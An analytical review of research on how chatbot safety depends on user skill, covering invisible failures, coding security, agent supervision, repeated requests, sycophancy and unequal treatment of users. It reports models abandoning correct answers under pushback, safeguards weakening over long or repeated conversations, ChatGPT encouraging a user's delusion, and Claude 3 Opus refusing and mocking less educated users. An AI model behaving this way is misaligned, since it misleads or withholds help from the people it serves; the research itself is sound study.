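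Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* reports that users built on earlier replies, rather than accepting the first one, in 85.7% of the sampled conversations. Users clarified their goal in about half of the conversations and gave an example of good output in around 41%. They told Claude how to work with them in only 30%, for example by asking it to push back on wrong assumptions. These figures probably overstate how often typical users do these things, because the sample excluded anyone who asked one question and left.

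Conversations with refinement were 5.6 times as likely as those without it to include a challenge to Claude's reasoning, though longer conversations also give people more chances to raise one. When Claude produced something that looked finished, such as code or a document, users gave more instructions at the start, clarifying their goal more often (by 14.7 percentage points) and giving more examples (13.4 points). But they were less likely to point out missing context (5.2 points), check facts (3.7 points) or ask for the reasoning (3.1 points). Some may have tested the code or shown the document to a colleague, which Anthropic couldn't observe.

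### Failures without a complaint

An invisible failure is a conversation that doesn't meet the user's goal, though the user shows no sign of noticing. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for failures in 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. They called a failure visible if the user reacted to it, such as by correcting the model or repeating the request, and mixed if the user reacted to some problems but missed others. Claude found a failure in 63% of the conversations. Of those failures, 79% were invisible, 12% were visible and 9% were mixed, so a company that relied on complaints would miss most of them.

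Invisible failures vary in how dangerous they are. In what the researchers call the confidence trap, the model gives a wrong answer with complete certainty and the user accepts it, and may then take a wrong dose, for example. In a silent mismatch, the model plausibly answers a question that the user didn't ask. The most common pattern was the walkaway, where the user leaves with the problem unsolved. That user may have seen that the reply was useless, so a failure can be invisible to a reader of the transcript without having fooled the user. Most of the conversations also contained only one message from the user, so they couldn't include a complaint about the reply. Among longer conversations, the share of failures that were invisible fell to 50%.

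In a later study, Potts and Sudhof examined whose failures go unnoticed in about 27,000 WildChat conversations. They found failures in 64% of conversations by the most fluent users and 24% of those by the least fluent. Only 22.1% of the most fluent users' failures were invisible, compared with 85.6% for the least fluent.

Those last two figures are shares of failures, and the two groups fail at very different rates. Multiplying gives the chance that any one conversation contains a wholly invisible failure:

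Most fluent: 0.64 × 0.221 = 0.14

Least fluent: 0.24 × 0.856 = 0.21

The same calculation works for the other kinds of failure.

| Share of all conversations | Most fluent users | Least fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 64% | 24% |
| Visible failure only | 38% | 3% |
| Mixed | 12% | under 1% |
| Invisible failure only | 14% | 21% |
| At least one invisible failure (mixed or invisible only) | 26% | 21% |

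The fourfold difference in shares shrinks to 14% for the most fluent users against 21% for the least fluent. In a mixed failure, the user reacts to part of the problem but misses something else. Counting mixed failures reverses the order, to 26% against 21%, so beginners run into more invisible failures only if the mixed ones are left out. The difference in reactions does hold up, since the most fluent users reacted to at least part of the problem in about 78% of their failures, and the least fluent in about 14%.

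### How much of this is due to fluency?

Fluent users attempt harder tasks, so Potts and Sudhof used a statistical model to adjust for task complexity. The results suggest that fluency does little to prevent failures. Each step up their four-level fluency scale raised the odds of a failure-free conversation by about 12%, while each extra point of task complexity cut those odds by about 40%. Fluency had a much stronger link with visibility, and each step roughly doubled the odds that a failure was visible.

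Even the small effect on success is uncertain, because the researchers also adjusted for conversation length. Fluent users tend to have long conversations anyway, whereas a beginner's conversation may run long mainly when something has gone wrong. Comparing conversations of equal length could therefore make fluency look protective even if it had no effect. The success measure creates a bias in the other direction, because any sign of failure made the conversation count as a failure, even if the user caught the mistake, had it fixed and left with the right answer.

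The link between fluency and visible failures is partly built into the definitions, because complaining about a bad answer both counts towards fluency and makes the failure visible. Passive acceptance, the strongest single sign of low fluency, makes a failure invisible. Researchers could avoid this overlap by testing people's fluency beforehand, or by measuring it in one set of conversations and counting failures in another. Either method would also rate people, whereas this study rated single conversations, so an expert who asked one careless question could be placed in the lowest group.

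LLMs produced all the labels. Three tagged each conversation for signs such as a factual error or a frustrated user, and Claude Opus 4.6 then classified the failure from a short summary of the tags. When Potts and Sudhof tested this method for their earlier paper, two LLMs agreed on 94% of the failure labels, compared with 86% when they read the transcripts. But both LLMs read the same summaries, so the higher figure partly reflects that they interpret a summary the same way. LLMs agreed less on the tags themselves. Cohen's kappa for whether a reply contained a factual error was 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers read transcripts by hand while designing the categories, but these figures measure only agreement between LLMs.

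Both researchers are at Bigspin AI, and Potts is also at Stanford University. Bigspin may benefit if developers worry about undetected failures. The researchers have released their code and data, so others can check the analysis.

The newest model in the fluency study was GPT-4.1-mini, and current models make fewer mistakes. For the earlier paper, the researchers gave 2,000 of the WildChat prompts to four newer models, and the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. They report that the remaining failures were still mostly invisible, but that result was almost inevitable because each conversation was just one old message and one new reply, with no user there to react.

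### Does experience bring success?

Time since sign-up is a cruder measure of skill than a fluency rating, but it doesn't depend on anything the user says in the conversation. In a report on learning curves, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had joined Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-term users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared users within the same narrow task, and 4 points when it also adjusted for model, country and type of use.

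These differences are modest, and learning may not explain all of them. Early adopters may have been more technical from the start. People who tried Claude, got poor results and gave up are missing from the group of longer-standing users. Claude also judged which conversations had succeeded, so an answer that looked right but wasn't could count as a success.

Subject knowledge seems to make a larger difference, at least in programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, an AI agent that edits files and runs programs to carry out a task. Claude rated how well each user understood the task, on a scale from novice to expert. Users didn't need a job in software to rate highly. For example, an accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert by stating exactly which accounting rules a program must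 enforce and spotting the case it got wrong.

Anthropic measured how often sessions reached "verified success", which required hard evidence such as a program passing its tests. After adjusting for the kind of work and its value, among other things, it found that novices' sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with intermediate or greater expertise. When a session ran into trouble, novices reached at least partial success 60% of the time, compared with about 80% for intermediate users and above. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

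This study has the same circularity as the WildChat study. Claude based its expertise ratings partly on what users asked it to verify and on who corrected whom, so a user who asks for tests looks more expert and also produces the evidence that counts as verified success. The gap across all sessions was narrower on the looser measure of at least partial success, which was 77% for novices and 91% to 92% for users rated intermediate or higher.

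Users may also question a model more when more is at stake. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao et al., 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. Conversations about trivial, easily reversed tasks averaged 6.5 turns, and those about high-stakes tasks averaged 12.4. People used the output unchanged in 21% of the trivial conversations but only 13% of the high-stakes ones. A fluency rating from a casual chat could therefore underestimate how carefully the same person would handle a contract.

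About half of the conversations contained friction, and users tried to recover in 78.7% of those. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 79% of failures in WildChat that drew no complaint, because a wrong answer that the user happily accepts may cause no friction. The labels also came from an LLM, whose instructions the Stanford team had refined using ten hand-labelled conversations per category.

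### Security that appears only on request

Studies of code can avoid some of these problems, because researchers can inspect a program for weaknesses regardless of what its user believed about it. Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, had an AI coding agent build two versions of six web applications, using prompts that were identical except that one ended with security requirements. Automated and manual checks confirmed 51 weaknesses in the versions built without the requirements and 24 in the versions built with them. In all six pairs, the version built with the requirements had fewer weaknesses, and none were rated critical or high in severity.

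The agent built each version only once, so some of the difference may be chance. The result also came from a whole section of requirements, which a beginner probably couldn't write. A vaguer request may achieve less. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) concludes that asking for "secure code" improves security only sometimes.

The models in that study could identify weaknesses in their own code. One left a comment in a program warning that it was "HIGHLY insecure in a real application". Someone who runs the program without reading the code won't see this warning, so they are less protected than a programmer who reads it, even though both have the same program.

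*WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) examined the WildChat conversations in which ChatGPT had written code, about 83,000, and found that users asked few questions about the code's security. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024. Because the finding concerns users in general, it can't show whether novices ask less often than professionals.

*Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) describes 102 conversations between developers and ChatGPT that mentioned security. In 69 of them, ChatGPT brought it up without a direct request, and 14 of those mentions led the user to ask more. One user learned about prepared statements, which stop attackers from inserting their own commands into database queries, and asked ChatGPT to rewrite the code with them. But 49 of the 69 conversations contained broad reminders, such as to keep privacy and security in mind, which a beginner can't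 do much with. Only 24 contained details suited to what the user was building.

A rough calculation shows how a request can make safety skill-dependent. Andročec's figures come to an average of 4 weaknesses per application with the security requirements and 8.5 without. If a(u) is the share of users at skill level u who supply such requirements, then

Average weaknesses = 4 × a(u) + 8.5 × (1 − a(u))

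Suppose that 60% of professionals and 10% of beginners supply the requirements (both shares are invented). Professionals would then average 5.8 weaknesses per application and beginners 8.05, using the same model on the same tasks. If the developer built the requirements into the product, both groups would average 4. This would remove the difference due to who supplies the requirements, but someone would still have to find the remaining weaknesses.

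Users also differ in how they look for faults in AI-generated code. For *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who practise vibe coding, which means describing a program in ordinary language and judging it mainly by whether it runs. Non-developers, novice developers and professionals, 54 of each, had broadly similar views of the code's quality, but their habits differed more. About 45% of professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and the only people who said they never checked were non-developers. Less experienced users also relied more on asking the model again than on finding the fault themselves. People may exaggerate how careful they are, but the survey suggests that beginners can know about the risk without being able to deal with it.

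### Supervising an agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether people catch an agent's mistakes. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code failed the checks supplied with the task, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, its code contained a silent defect, an error that passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Because everyone used the same agent on the same tasks, the experiment comes close to measuring skill-dependent safety directly.

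Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents had no detectable link with success. The exact percentages are uncertain because the groups were small (beginners fixed two defects out of twelve) and participants rated their own skill. A sample of 36 could also be too small to detect a moderate benefit from AI experience. And frequent use isn't the same as fluency, since a person can hand work to an agent every day without questioning it. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that people learn to catch errors simply by using AI more.

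Participants who missed a defect usually didn't suspect it. In 34 of 43 such cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on those tasks, compared with 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect.

Feedback may help users fix silent defects. Participants fixed 27.8% of them in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after seeing their earlier results, though practice could also explain the improvement. The effect of a visible failure seemed to wear off quickly. Participants fixed half of the silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of eleven when a correct task came in between.

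Outside the laboratory, people tend to approve fewer of an agent's actions as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions behind them. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every action in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when needed.

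That is plausible, since the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction. But a person who approves each action has less need to interrupt, so the higher rate doesn't show that experienced users catch more mistakes. Anthropic's data also don't show which approach, if either, led to less harm.

A beginner's approvals may not offer much protection. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 people who use coding agents, cites earlier research in which users approved permission requests without paying much attention. The developers surveyed wanted agents to be reliable, and their actions to be limited in scope, easy to observe and reversible, before giving agents more autonomy. Limiting what an agent can do would also protect beginners, because it works even if the user never notices a mistake, whereas reversibility helps only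 after somebody notices that something is wrong.

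## Persistence, repeated requests and long conversations

Fluent users rarely stop at the first reply, but persistence isn't always a sign of skill. A man who wants to hear that a lump is harmless can keep asking a chatbot until he gets that answer.

Persistence means continuing after an unsatisfactory answer. A user can ask the question again, dispute the answer or just keep talking, and any of these can make the user safer or less safe.

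### Asking again

Suppose that each attempt at a question has probability p of producing an unsafe answer, and that attempts are independent. All k attempts are safe with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one unsafe answer is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of producing an unsafe response, the chance of getting at least one is 18% after 10 attempts and about 64% after 50. Testing the same system with only one attempt per question would give a safety rate of 98%.

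Asking repeatedly can lower or raise a user's risk, depending on how they use the answers. If the man with the lump asks three times and goes with the majority, he is misled only when at least two answers are unsafe, which happens about 0.1% of the time. If he stops at the first answer he likes, each further attempt adds to his risk.

Some questions are much more likely than others to cause failures, so repeated attempts at the same question are not independent. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, the agents were compromised in 46.0% of cases in a single run. If runs were independent, this would have risen to about 91% within four runs, but it rose only to 55.0%, so most of the cases that survived one run survived all four.

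An average failure rate of p = 0.02 could mean a 2% risk on every question, or certain failure on 2% of questions and no risk on the rest. If a user asks a randomly chosen question fifty times, the chance of at least one failure is 64% in the first case and 2% in the second. If repeats of the same question are independent, using the average p in 1 − (1 − p)^n therefore gives an upper bound on the risk over n attempts. This bound no longer holds within a single chat, where the model can see its earlier refusal and the user can change the wording.

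Even if a model rarely gives harmful answers, repeating a request can eventually produce one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B with 313 plainly worded harmful requests. When asked once, the model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 samples per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A program can send the same question 10,000 times, and a popular chatbot may get it from 10,000 people. Llama-3.1-8B is small and old, so newer models may do much better.

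*The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends sampling each prompt at least three times, because a single sample disagreed with the majority of 20 on about 7.5% of prompts. But the majority result is a poor guide to what a persistent user can get. A request that the model refuses 15 times out of 20 counts as refused, yet someone who tries ten times has about a 94% chance of getting an answer. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that failure estimates settle after roughly 20 to 50 samples, but even 50 safe answers in a row are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%.

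### Disputing a correct answer

LLMs tend to agree with users even when this makes their answers less accurate, which researchers call sycophancy. Earlier studies cited by *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) found that challenges such as "Are you sure?" led chat models to drop a correct answer on 10% to 80% of items, depending on the model and the wording.

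Newer models still yield to repeated pressure from users. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 medical cases, with an LLM playing the patient. After the model ranked the five most likely diagnoses, the patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding any symptoms. On average, the models put the patient's diagnosis at the top of the list in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was close to the right answer. In those close cases, Claude Sonnet 5 did so 10.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 15.7%. The researchers chose these two models because free chatbots use them.

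When patients only expressed doubt, without naming an illness, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations. Some of those changes may have corrected a wrong diagnosis. But when patients insisted on a false belief in exam-style cases, every model became less accurate, and the two consumer models lost about 12 percentage points on the close cases. The researchers had switched off extended reasoning, which might have helped the models resist.

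*Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge* reports a much lower rate, with five frontier models giving way in 7.1% of responses across 200 clinical cases. Each case started from a unanimous correct treatment, so the answers were probably easier to defend. A finding in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) fits this explanation. On moral questions, an opposing opinion moved models about 40 percentage points more when their own repeated answers were nearly evenly split than when they were unanimous.

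Huang and Zhang tested eleven frontier models and found that a single sycophancy score can mislead. Stating the opposite opinion raised GPT-5-mini's rate of changed answers by 38.1 points, while a mild challenge raised it by only 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the challenge had the larger effect, raising the rate by 21.7 points compared with 13.1 for the opinion. Claude Opus 5 showed no change on these questions.

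### Tone and claimed expertise

The tone of a challenge affects whether a model yields, but no tone works best on every model. The models Huang and Zhang tested yielded less to insults than to polite challenges. But *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model yielded more to more aggressive challenges. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), bare doubt worked better than an emotional appeal on a Qwen model and worse on a Llama model.

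Studies of claimed expertise seem to conflict too. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, ran 1.2 million trials on five open-weight models, using 500 medical questions and a false claim for each. When users challenged an answer the model had already given, the odds that it yielded were 2.62 times as high for a self-described physician as for a layperson. The actual rates were 9.0% and 5.1%. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, asked 14 open models 42,000 factual questions and found that "I am an expert in this area" had almost the same effect as "I am not an expert". Saying "we think" instead of "I think" had a much larger harmful effect.

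The difference may come from the kind of expertise claimed. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) argues that models respond more to recognised roles, such as a board-certified physician, than to descriptions of skill. Doctors are less likely than laypeople to hold a false medical belief, but if this is right, a model is less likely to correct a doctor who does hold one and mentions their job. Laypeople can also easily claim to be doctors.

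Ping and colleagues found that when users challenged a model's answer, citing fake evidence made the model less likely to give way. Models gave way in 8.7% of challenges without evidence and 5.7% of those citing several invented sources. When the false claim came in the first message, fake sources made models more likely to accept it.

### When disputing helps

Disputing an answer can also repair it. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked four small open models multiple-choice questions and replied to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" If a is the model's initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers it then corrects and k the share of right answers it abandons, then

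Change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

Disputing every answer therefore helps only if a is below c/(c + k). When allowed a full reply, Qwen3-4B corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, so the break-even accuracy was 76%. Its initial accuracy was 66%, and disputing raised it by 5.7 points. When Lee cut replies off at 96 tokens (a few sentences), the model corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers and the benefit disappeared.

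Other researchers found that models corrected fewer of their wrong answers. The two small models in the Qwen and Llama study abandoned over 40% of their right answers and corrected at most 14% of their wrong ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that neither empty challenges nor asking again led models to correct wrong answers. Reply length may explain some of this disagreement, but models also differ in how they reconsider. On arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 redid the calculation under pressure and usually ended up with the right answer, while Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without showing any work.

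Lee's rule covers a user who disputes everything. A knowledgeable user disputes a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones, so let those shares be w and r:

Change in accuracy = (1 − a)cw − akr

A hypothetical model with Qwen3-4B's rates of correcting and caving but an initial accuracy of 90% would lose 7.9 percentage points of accuracy if the user disputed every answer. For disputes to raise its accuracy, the user would have to be more than about 2.8 times as likely to dispute a wrong answer as a right one. As models become more accurate, disputing every answer does more harm unless they also get better at keeping correct answers when challenged, and knowing when to object matters more.

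### Twenty-five turns of disagreement

Most of these experiments stop after one or a few challenges. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested models in arguments of up to 25 turns. An LLM played a user with a false belief (for example, that traffic lights detect cars by weight) and tailored each objection to the tested model's last reply. Simulated users often fail to push back, so the researchers instructed this one never to concede. A judge recorded when the tested model endorsed the belief as a general truth.

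| Model | Endorsed the false belief by turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% |

These figures include the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model didn't give the correct position at first. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have affected its own score. Models resisted stereotypes better than factual errors. GPT-5.6 Terra endorsed none of the stereotypes by turn 5 and 20% by turn 25.

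Tang and colleagues also varied the simulated user, allowing a rare comparison of skill with time. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in by turn 5 on 20% of questions when the objections came from a fixed script, and on 50% when the user adapted them. The more skilled user therefore got the model to give in sooner. But a user played by a weaker LLM succeeded on 75% of questions by turn 25, well above the stronger LLM's rate at turn 5.

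The model weakened its position after 44.3% of the turns that used emotional appeals, compared with 20% to 26% for other approaches. The simulated user chose when to use each tactic, so the difference may partly reflect timing. The result is still worrying for people in distress, who may appeal to emotion without intending it as a tactic.

### The same facts, spread over several messages

Models can also do worse in long conversations when nobody disagrees. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compares the performance of 15 models on six kinds of task when the instructions came all at once and when they came in pieces. As *MAIGO* (2026) explains, an LLM played the user and chose which piece to reveal next, and only the final answer counted. Performance was 30% to 40% lower on average with instructions in pieces. Strong models of the time, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1,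 lost about as much as small ones.

The models did much better in a control condition where they received all the pieces in one message, so the loss wasn't due to information going missing when the researchers split the instructions. *SeDT* (2026) breaks the loss into a 16% fall in aptitude, roughly how well a model does in its best runs, and a 112% rise in unreliability, the gap between its best and worst runs. The models could often still do the task, but their success varied much more from run to run.

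This matters for people who, like many in the Oxford trial, leave out important details at first. A symptom mentioned in the fourth message may affect the answer less than it would have in the first. The control condition suggests that opening a new chat and putting everything into one message would help. A fluent user might think of that, but a beginner probably wouldn't.

Developers can also reduce these losses through training. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), training Llama-3.1-8B to wait for the whole task before answering raised its accuracy on split instructions from 44.7% to 71.7%. The 2025 losses may therefore overstate the problem in today's models.

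### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that violates its safeguards.

Allan Brooks spent nearly a month in a conversation in which ChatGPT encouraged his belief that the fate of the world depended on him. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analysed the transcripts, which run to over a million words, and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages, but this evidently didn't stop the problem. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI did not at first search conversations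 for signs of psychological distress.

By October 2025, OpenAI had added reminders to take breaks and built a test from long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's latest models stayed over 95% reliable in these conversations, but does not specify whether that figure is per reply or per conversation. If it is per reply, a model that is 95% reliable could still have a high chance of failing at least once in a long conversation.

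In May 2026 OpenAI introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry warning signs from one chat into later ones. A long history can protect a user because a request that looks harmless alone may look different after earlier mentions of suicide. OpenAI reported in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that its updates improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It did not give the starting rates, so outsiders cannot calculate how many failures remain.

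Outside testers were still finding serious problems that autumn. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Common Sense Media found failures in five areas. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that the product's warnings to parents had not worked. These findings concern the product as a whole, so they don't show whether long conversations remain its weak point.

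### What takes skill and what takes only time

Repeating a request or continuing a conversation until the safeguards weaken takes only time. Disputing an answer is nearly as easy, since even a beginner can type "Are you sure?" Deliberately evading safeguards can take more skill because it may involve planning across many messages, but simply repeating a request sometimes works.

Persistence is harder to use for protection. Users need AI fluency to compare several answers instead of keeping their favourite, or to notice that a conversation has gone wrong and start a new one. They need subject knowledge to dispute only the wrong answers. Beginners therefore face most of the dangers of persistence but get few of its benefits, and someone in distress may be the least able to stop.

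S(u), the chance of a safe outcome at skill level u, therefore needs a second variable. S(u, k) would be the chance that a user at that level comes to no harm within k attempts or turns. Two groups could look equally safe at k = 1 but have very different chances of avoiding harm at k = 50.

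## The same question from different people: wording, background and vulnerability

Two people can ask a chatbot the same thing with equal persistence, and one may still be less safe than the other. The model may reply differently depending on who seems to be asking, or it may give both the same reply, which suits one but harms the other.

S(u), the chance of a safe outcome at skill level u, combines the two effects. Let P(r | u) be the chance that a user receives reply r, and h(r, u) the chance that this reply leaves that user unharmed. Then

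S(u) = Σ P(r | u) h(r, u)

where the sum runs over all possible replies. In an invented example, a model's replies are either full or shortened. Ana gets the full reply 90% of the time and Ben 70%. The full reply is safe for Ana 98% of the time and for Ben 90%, while the shortened one is safe for them 90% and 75% of the time. Ana's overall chance of a safe outcome is 97.2% and Ben's is 85.5%. If Ben received the same mix of replies as Ana, his chance would rise only to 88.5%. Unequal treatment therefore explains 3 of the 11.7 points between them, and the rest arises because the same replies are riskier for Ben.

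Researchers usually study one effect at a time. They either change the apparent user and compare the replies, or keep the reply the same and change the person reading it.

### Biographies before exam questions

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question. They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

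The biographies were unsubtle. "Dr. Sharon Williams" was a world-renowned neuroscientist from Boston who played the violin. "Jimmy", from a small town in Texas, hadn't had "much schoolin'" and fixed old cars. "Alexei" described his Russian village in broken English. On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than with no biography. On SciQ, the effect was clear for Claude, weaker for Llama and not significant for GPT-4.

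Jimmy and Dr. Williams differ in much more than education, so the researchers also wrote matched biographies with the same hobbies and very similar language. The table gives accuracy on SciQ.

| Biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 96.2% | 88.7% |
| American, highly educated | 94.1% | 95.4% | 67.4% |
| Iranian, highly educated | 94.8% | 96.0% | 77.0% |
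| American, less educated | 91.7% | 96.2% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3% | 95.4% | 66.0% |

Claude's accuracy fell by 26 points for the less educated Iranian, but by only 4 for the less educated American and 1 for the highly educated Iranian, so most of the drop came from the combination of less education and Iranian nationality. Llama did badly with every biography, including the highly educated American's, which suggests that any irrelevant text before the question could make this small model perform worse. If the experiment had used only one biography, researchers might have mistaken that effect for prejudice.

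Part of Claude's drop came from refusals, which the researchers did not count as correct answers. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when given no biography, 3.01% for less educated Americans and 3.77% for highly educated foreigners. It declined to tell a user from a Russian village when ovulation usually occurs in the menstrual cycle, though it answered the same question for others. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of those to less educated users and under 1% of those to highly educated users.

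Some of these replies were in a mock dialect, and in one of them Claude described its limited "schoolin'". It seems to have treated the biography as a character to play. If so, it may have given some wrong answers because it was impersonating an uneducated person. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest other causes, including prejudice in the training data and feedback from human raters, who may reward answers that confirm what they already believe.

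An LLM wrote most of the biographies, and the researchers acknowledge that LLMs tend to caricature the people they imitate. Few people introduce themselves at such length before asking a question. But chatbots with memory now keep facts about a user between conversations, so a model may well have something like a biography when it answers.

Later researchers have asked which clues about a user affect a model's answers. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) examines whether the 2024 penalty appears only when users state their identity or also when dialect alone hints at it. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) reports that answers to questions about benefits differed significantly between men and non-binary people when users stated their gender, but not when the only clue was a name. A name is a poor clue that someone is non-binary, though, so this doesn't show that models ignore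 names in general. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five open-weight models and found that stating any identity changed the length of the answers, but users who claimed to be experts still received the usual safety caveats.

### Newer models leave things out

*MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 60 low-risk health questions about subjects such as HPV vaccination. The researchers wrote versions of each question that signalled high or low health literacy. The high-literacy versions used accurate medical terms and well-structured sentences, while the low-literacy versions were vaguer and less technical. They also varied the language (English or Chinese) and the level of formality, which helped them separate poor medical vocabulary from informality.

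The five models answered every question, and two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 replies. The replies differed in what they left out. An LLM judge rated oversimplification from 1 to 5, with higher scores for replies that dropped more of the medical substance. Low-literacy wording raised this score by 0.08 to 0.15 points, depending on the model. It also made replies slightly less complete and slightly less useful for deciding what to do next. Informality alone had almost no effect on oversimplification.

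These differences are small. The average score was 2.95 for Llama 3.3 70B and 2.16 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a user with little medical vocabulary would gain about five times as much by switching from Llama to DeepSeek as by learning to write like a high-literacy user. The high-literacy questions also gave clearer context, so some of the extra content in the replies may have been a response to a better question.

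This is reassuring compared with the behaviour of Claude 3 Opus, but Xu and colleagues didn't use biographies, so their results can't show whether current models would treat Alexei fairly. They also left out medium- and high-risk questions, where an omitted warning could matter much more.

### Typing errors, tone and imperfect English

In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues altered patients' messages in ways that shouldn't affect medical advice. They took questions from cancer patients and from a Reddit forum, then added typing errors or extra spaces, changed the capital letters, or had an LLM rewrite the message in a hesitant or "colourful" (dramatic) tone. Four models from the GPT-4 and Llama 3 era answered the original and altered messages.

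Models sometimes change their advice even when a message stays the same, so the researchers subtracted that background rate. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, for advice on whether patients could manage at home.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Wrongly switched to managing at home |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
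| Hesitant tone | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 5.9 |

The last column counts switches in only one direction, so its figures would rise even if typing errors just made the advice more erratic, with more wrong switches both towards home care and away from it. That may be what happened, since overall accuracy on these messages didn't change. In a separate test of diagnosis, accuracy fell by about 7 points with typing errors, but it fell by about as much when the researchers swapped the patient's gender or put the text in capitals. Gourabathina and colleagues interpret their results as general brittleness, not as evidence that any particular change reliably pushes advice in one direction.

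A dramatic message may also give a doctor a different impression of the case. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had ten physicians judge original and rewritten cases, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. On the original cases, GPT-4o matched the majority judgment 91.7% of the time and individual physicians 90.5%. A colourful tone cut GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points.

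Some rewrites may have accidentally changed the medical meaning, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority judgment had stayed the same. Averaged over changes of tone and gender, accuracy rose by 0.8 points for physicians and fell by 3.6 for GPT-4o and 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B. This selection guarantees that physicians look steady as a group, which partly explains the difference between them and the models. The models' losses are still informative because the physicians saw no reason to change the advice in these cases. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) similarly reports that gender and style affected models' treatment advice more than clinicians'.

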